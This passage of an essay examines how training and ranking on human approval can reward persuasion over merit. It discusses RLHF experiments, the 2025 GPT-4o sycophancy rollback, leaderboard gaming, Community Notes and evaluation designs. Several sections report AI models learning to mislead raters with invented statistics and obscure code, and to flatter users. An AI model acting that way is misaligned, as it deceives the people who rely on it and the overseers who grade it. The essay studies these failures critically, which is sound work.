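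| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first setting, raters did worse than chance once the models had been trained. The trained reading models invented statistics and quotations that were more convincing, and contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program, but raters found the fault only in the original. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less.

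*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 re-examination published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 480. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text was too short to settle the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, so the model usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models couldn't have recognised it either, because they saw the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story. In the reruns, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time and focused on the argument.

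The re-examination then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story, a newer Llama model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. With the shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in a rerun of the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else, perhaps the older model, contributed to the decline in the rerun.

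Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long source. This defence is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried person, but weaker for the model being trained, since a company that wanted correct answers about a story would let the model read it. The original paper also presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts.

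The re-examination didn't repeat the human study or overturn its result that people with access to the passage accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The experiment shows that a model learns to write persuasive wrong answers when it can't find the right ones and the reward depends only on how an argument sounds. The programming result is better supported, though about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged code that was hard to read.

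Micah Carroll, joint first author of Williams and colleagues' study, also advised the re-examination. The re-examination accepts that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people, and says this has already happened in a deployed product trained on users' reactions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

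OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

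OpenAI hasn't published the weights for each signal. As with Facebook's points for likes and comments, changing the weights can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one, even if each signal is as accurate as before.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. The new version also did well on ratings and usage in a small user trial. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

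*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions, and users preferred the replies of one called HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

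The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained, and one who jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal got the reply that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. That version was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

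Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced GPT‑4o's flattery to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. This suggests that the forecast of approval was right and that users did like the flattery. But a person rating one reply can't see that the model praises everyone, or what a month of such praise would do. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may therefore have liked each compliment but disliked the pattern, much as the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example wants each potato chip but not the whole bowl.

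Some users liked the pattern too. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some people complained that they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported protests when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. By then, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, about 100,000 people, still chose it every day. This group was self-selected and may have valued the model's warmth more than its agreement. The thumbs data can't separate the two.

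The case fits the definition of substitution well. OpenAI had stated in writing that it didn't want sycophancy, but the approval data conflicted with that aim, and the company followed the data, believing the model had improved. The public record contains no independent measurement of the model's sycophancy before and after the update. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials look good.

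How many users return daily, a measure on which HH also did well, is no safer a guide than thumbs-up ratings. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but it does mean that a rise in use could come from people who are doing badly. In October 2025, an OpenAI memo nonetheless set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

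### What voting leaderboards reward

Developers also compete publicly for approval. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

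"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. If all 27 had been equally good, and chance gave each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating would have been about 20 points too high. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove that error, but not the advantage of a version that voters really prefer, whether for its accuracy or its charm.

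Companies whose models appear more often also collect more prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 30 per cent. They then trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Part of the gain may be real improvement at the kind of thing people ask chatbots, but the researchers interpret it as the model fitting the leaderboard rather than becoming better in general.

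Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and whose models the site had shown less often than they expected. The researchers disclose this, and much of their evidence comes from public records. In December 2024, after they had first raised concerns, the site published a policy promising to show models at consistent rates, but the researchers still saw large differences. They recommend that the site publish every score, limit each company to about three private versions at a time, choose contests to reduce uncertainty, and apply the same rules for removing models to everyone.

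These reforms would make the ratings a fairer measure of what voters prefer, but they wouldn't help voters notice a false statement in a fluent answer. Developers also train reward models on the site's votes, so voters' preferences affect more than the rankings.

### Agreement in preference data

If raters generally prefer agreement, models trained on their choices should become sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three collections of human choices: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. For HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, people in five countries compared answers in a project designed to record differences in values.

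Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so the Meta researchers had a language model assess each user's claim as well as the reply. It rated replies from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 examples, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92 per cent of the time. The table compares the preferred reply with the alternative.

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Difference (points) |
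| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

In all three collections, the preferred reply was on average slightly more agreeable. When the replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections and 52 per cent in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the difference is often largest where agreement is appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, for example, it was 14.2 points for valid factual claims. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

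That conclusion is more convincing for Community Alignment than for Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, the largest reported difference for any kind of claim was 23.4 points, for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader had labelled invalid. The same difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users, who were choosing between chatbots for themselves, seem to have liked hearing that they were right when they were wrong about a quarrel or a moral question. The instructions and the choice of raters may explain much of the contrast, although the datasets also contain different conversations.

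A small average preference could still have a large effect, because training can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these choices, so they couldn't measure the size of this amplification.

The researchers trained models with another possible source of sycophancy, the written instructions of an LLM judge. Claude Opus wrote scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It was not asked to reward agreement, but in the guide for social harmony it wrote that the judge should avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model against guides for 20 values, and against opposite guides that played each value down. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases when trained with the original guides and 36.9 per cent when trained with the opposite ones.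 The gap was consistent across all 20 values and had grown throughout training.

The researchers chose those values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random produced gaps in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a merit target can produce sycophancy, just as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can, if its stated standards don't distinguish kindness from agreement.

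Models can also become more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to invite undue agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, which El and Zou had used to simulate readers. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Williams and colleagues' model used similar information to single out vulnerable users, but nobody had rewarded these 14 models for doing so.

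## Using a reaction forecast and a merit judgement together

The simplest way for an editor to use both a reaction forecast and a merit judgement is to combine their scores. In the first worked case of the earlier model, if the two evaluators' errors are unrelated, the best weighted average has a correlation of about 0.57 with merit and a gain of 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for the forecast alone. With the Weibo figures, adding the forecast raises the judge's gain only from 0.37 to 0.38.

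In a weighted average, a high forecast raises an item's score. Other methods use the forecast as a baseline and check whether approval exceeds what people would have predicted.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer to a question and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

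Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 65 people out of 100 say yes, because Philadelphia is the famous city, and 35 say no. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and predict that 90 per cent will say yes. The no voters know how common the mistake is and predict 70 per cent. The average prediction is then

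0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 70 = 83 per cent

"Yes" gets 65 per cent of the votes, but people predicted it would get 83 per cent. "No" gets 35 per cent, more than the 17 per cent predicted, so the rule picks "no" even though the majority said "yes".

Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two worlds. Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would say yes if it weren't. The majority says yes in both worlds, so a majority vote can't be used to distinguish them. People who know these percentages, but not which world they live in, will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. The real vote will be at one end of that range, so the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because two questions can have identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers.

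Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals and 14 per cent for general knowledge. In another test, people guessed the prices of 90 artworks. They tended to guess low because most works are cheap. A typical art professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive about 30 per cent of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The rule corrected for this by requiring about 25 per cent of the votes for a high valuation instead of 50 per cent.

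Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panels that judge scientific or artistic merit. The art test supports this only weakly, because a price reflects what buyers will pay, which is itself a reaction.

### When the rule fails

The rule works only if some people know the answer and also know that others don't. If the 35 no voters had assumed that everyone knew about Harrisburg, and predicted that only 10 per cent would say yes, the average prediction would have been 62 per cent and the rule would have wrongly picked yes. It also fails if the available evidence is misleading, and it can fail when there are more than two possibilities. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) constructs a case with three possible states of the world in which a version of the rule based on people's average beliefs picks the wrong one.

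Questions of taste are harder still. Suppose readers predict that 20 per cent of them will prefer an experimental story, but 40 per cent do. The story may have merits that each reader expected the others to miss, or its admirers may have underestimated how common their taste is. The guarantee doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it holds only when a fact influences how people vote.

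Peer review may suit the method better, because reviewers often have some idea of what will impress their colleagues for the wrong reasons. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) proposes asking each reviewer to predict another reviewer's rating and using the predictions to correct for shared bias.

Respondents could cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. An earlier scheme by Prelec, the Bayesian truth serum, discourages this by paying people according to a score:

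score = log(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) − penalty for inaccurate predictions

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In the Philadelphia example, using natural logarithms, the first part of the score gives a no voter 0.87 and a yes voter −0.24. The penalty then lowers the yes voter's score by 0.23 and the no voter's by 0.01. If the group is large, everyone else is honest, and Prelec's assumptions about how people form beliefs hold, then being honest gives a person the best expected score. The organiser can calculate the scores without knowing the right answer.

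### Language models as the crowd

A developer could ask a panel of language models for both a reaction forecast and a merit judgement, but the results so far are discouraging. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions 25 times each. No way of combining the answers, including the surprisingly popular rule, was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time.

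The models predicted one another's answers much better than they identified the truth, and they tended to make the same mistakes. Some pairs agreed more often than chance even when the researchers showed them random characters and told them to pick a letter from A to D. A panel like this rarely contains a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the others will be wrong.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the poor results. The rule corrects a bias in human crowds, which tend to underestimate how many people will give the right answer. If language models have less of this bias, the correction does more harm than good. Ai and colleagues propose an inverse version, which infers the predictions from how the models' answers have correlated on other questions. Their methods consistently beat majority voting, including on a collection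 of preferences between AI answers. In that collection, the right answer is the recorded preference, so that result isn't evidence about merit.

The truth serum may be more useful for estimating confidence. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the scheme was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, but its confidence levels had 21 to 32 per cent less error when compared with how often the panel was right.

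Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a small model. For each true-or-false question, the model gave 64 answers, each with a prediction, and the researchers rewarded each answer with its truth-serum score. The prompts included a user's opinion. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer in response to the opinion from 23 to 4 per cent. It also raised the model's accuracy under this pressure from 80 to 93 per cent, although it did not use the correct answers.

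The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once. A related scheme that rewards rarer answers but asks for no predictions worked about as well, so the comparison with a forecast may not explain the improvement. But the truth serum's benefit disappeared when the researchers removed its reward for accurate predictions. In that run and one other, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. A unanimous group that predicts its own unanimity gets a score of zero, so training then cannot correct the problem.

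### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach corrections to posts, also discounts predictable approval. Contributors write notes and rate other people's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until 28 February 2022, a simple majority decided which notes to show, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The platform then switched to "bridging", which looks for notes that people on opposing sides both find helpful. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the model:

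expected rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A program estimates all these quantities from the ratings alone. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. It therefore accounts for the approval expected from partisanship, and the helpfulness term measures what is left. X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and it passes some further checks.

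Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and the first two terms add up to 0.2 for everyone. All 80 raters at +1 call note A helpful, and all 20 at −1 call it unhelpful. In each group, 70 per cent call note B helpful.

| Note | Average rating | Viewpoint | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

Majority voting would favour note A, but only note B reaches 0.40. (The real model also pulls its estimates towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings.)

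Bridging is still a reaction target because it measures whether people on both sides call a note helpful, and nobody has to check the note against its sources. Both sides could share a mistake, or one side could reject a true correction. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) also explains that X's model has only one axis of viewpoint, which X says avoids overfitting. People who agree across the main divide could therefore still disagree along another.

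The evidence that notes are accurate is good but narrow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate. Notes may be less reliable on subjects with less expert consensus for raters to draw on.

Community Notes has poor coverage. Laprevotte reports that X shows about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, shows 6 per cent. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that 93.1 per cent of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the US midterm elections carried no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 of the posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 190. In an earlier study reported by Fortune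 (2024), 74 per cent of 283 misleading election posts lacked accurate notes. The two studies chose their posts differently, so they don't show that coverage got worse.

Part of the problem is a shortage of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the model in effect adds about nine ratings of zero to every note, so a note whose real ratings average 0.6 after subtracting the other terms needs 18 of them to reach 0.40. A third of the notes that passed every other check would eventually have qualified if they had kept getting similar ratings, but many stopped receiving ratings after the first day.

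More ratings wouldn't help when one side rejects the correction. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a rumour that a challenger had received none of 24,000 votes. People and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes saying this was false, but none reached the required agreement despite plenty of ratings. One post spreading the rumour had 4.6 million views. On such topics, bridging lets a determined group block an accurate correction.

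The system may also encourage raters to forecast instead of judge. Since September 2022, contributors have needed a record of agreeing with the final verdict on notes before they can write their own. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters in the minority then moved towards the majority. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their ideological agreement with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters seem to be predicting the majority's verdict, as in Keynes's newspaper competition, but the correlation would also have fallen if they had become fairer. Elon Musk also bought the platform in October 2022, so the new rule wasn't the only change.

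### Scoring by declared editorial standards

Publishers can state what they value and score articles against it, instead of relying on agreement among users. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) tested this for the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Senior editors had drawn up four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity (attention to under-reported communities), relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to problems. Twenty-seven editors rated some or all of 30 articles, and eight language models from 2024 rated the same articles with a separate prompt for each criterion.

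The researchers ranked the articles by average score and compared each model's top five with the editors'. They report a 75 per cent overlap for the best two models, Qwen 72B and Mistral NeMo. Two lists of five can't overlap by 75 per cent, and the lists they print share four articles, or 80 per cent. Three of the models matched only two of the editors' five. Five articles picked at random from the 30 would include 0.83 of the editors' choices on average, so the best models did much better than chance, but a different set of 30 articles could easily have changed the order of the models.

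The editors' average ratings were fairly reliable, with coefficients from 0.75 for "forward-looking" to 0.94 for in-depth analysis, but averaging hides a lot of disagreement. If each average came from about 15 editors, the agreement between individual editors would be only about 0.16 and 0.52. A model that matches the average on "forward-looking" may therefore differ from most of the editors' own ratings.

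Readers can see and dispute declared standards. Mel and Noir propose that editors use the scores as a threshold for selecting articles. A publisher could then rank the articles that pass by predicted reaction, so an article that fails the standards would be excluded however popular it was predicted to be. But the study didn't measure how readers responded to the articles, so it can't show whether the models followed the criteria or favoured articles that would have been popular anyway.

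### Testing on pairs where popularity and merit disagree

Overall accuracy can't show whether an evaluator is judging merit or predicting popularity. Suppose the more popular item is also the better one in 90 per cent of test pairs. An evaluator that follows popularity and ignores merit will score 90 per cent on merit, higher than one that judges merit and is right 80 per cent of the time. Only the pairs in which the less popular item is better can distinguish the two.

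A developer could therefore build a test with 100 pairs in which popularity and merit agree and 100 in which they disagree. The table shows the expected number of correct merit judgements for each of four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Agreeing pairs | Disagreeing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the more popular item | 100 | 0 |
| Predicts popularity with 80% accuracy | 80 | 20 |
| Judges merit with 80% accuracy | 80 | 80 |
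| Guesses | 50 | 50 |

The second and third evaluators are identical on the agreeing pairs and opposite on the disagreeing ones. A score well below 50 on the disagreeing pairs indicates the evaluator leans towards popularity. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so a score of 20 would be clear evidence of this leaning, while a score of 45 could easily be chance. The gaps in merit should also be similar in both sets, because otherwise the disagreeing pairs might be harder to judge.

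As in the earlier model, the popularity follower can select better, but here only if popularity and merit agree on more than 80 per cent of the pairs it compares in use.

Mistakes in the merit labels matter much more when a test uses only pairs on which popularity and merit disagree. Suppose the more popular item is also the better one in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and labellers get 10 per cent of pairs wrong, regardless of which item is more popular. Of the 100 pairs where the less popular item is better, 90 will be labelled correctly. But 90 of the other 900 will be labelled wrongly and will also appear to be disagreements. Half of the apparent disagreements will then be labelling errors, and a perfect merit judge would score only 50 per cent on them. If a second, independent panel labels these pairs and the developer keeps only those on which both panels agree, the share of errors falls to about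 10 per cent.

The labellers should know the subject, apply the declared standards and not see votes, citations or authors' names. They shouldn't come from the audience whose reaction is used to measure popularity, or earn anything by agreeing with the final result. A language model is a poor substitute for human labellers because it may share the evaluator's bias towards familiar arguments or difficult prose. Labellers should check the sources when they judge factual work. For fiction, the developer should say who was on the panel and how often its members disagreed.

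Laprevotte comes close to this design in comparing X's rule for showing notes with an alternative. The alternative shows a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for a set number of notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, it showed 75.4 per cent of the notes that X had shown, plus 35,945 that X had not. A separate sample of raters found the notes that only X's rule showed about as helpful as those that only the alternative showed. Those raters were reporting helpfulness, so the comparison doesn't show which rule's notes are more accurate. The Weibo notes that have both human quality scores and engagement totals would suit a full test.

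A developer has to repeat the test after using the evaluator to train a model or select outputs, because the original pairs don't include the new kinds of text that optimisation favours. The developer should pair outputs from before and after training and ask new labellers, who don't know which is which, to judge their merit. If the evaluator prefers the later output in 90 per cent of pairs and the labellers prefer it in 50 per cent, the training has raised the score without improving the work. Each repeat should use new pairs, because repeatedly adjusting the evaluator to do well on the old ones makes them a less reliable test.

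Community Notes is due for such a retest, because the finding that 98 per cent of vaccine notes were accurate comes from before X admitted AI writers, when no model had learned what raters approve of. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer now produces 52 per cent of the notes that X shows broadly. Input from the community guides both its training and its choice of notes to submit.
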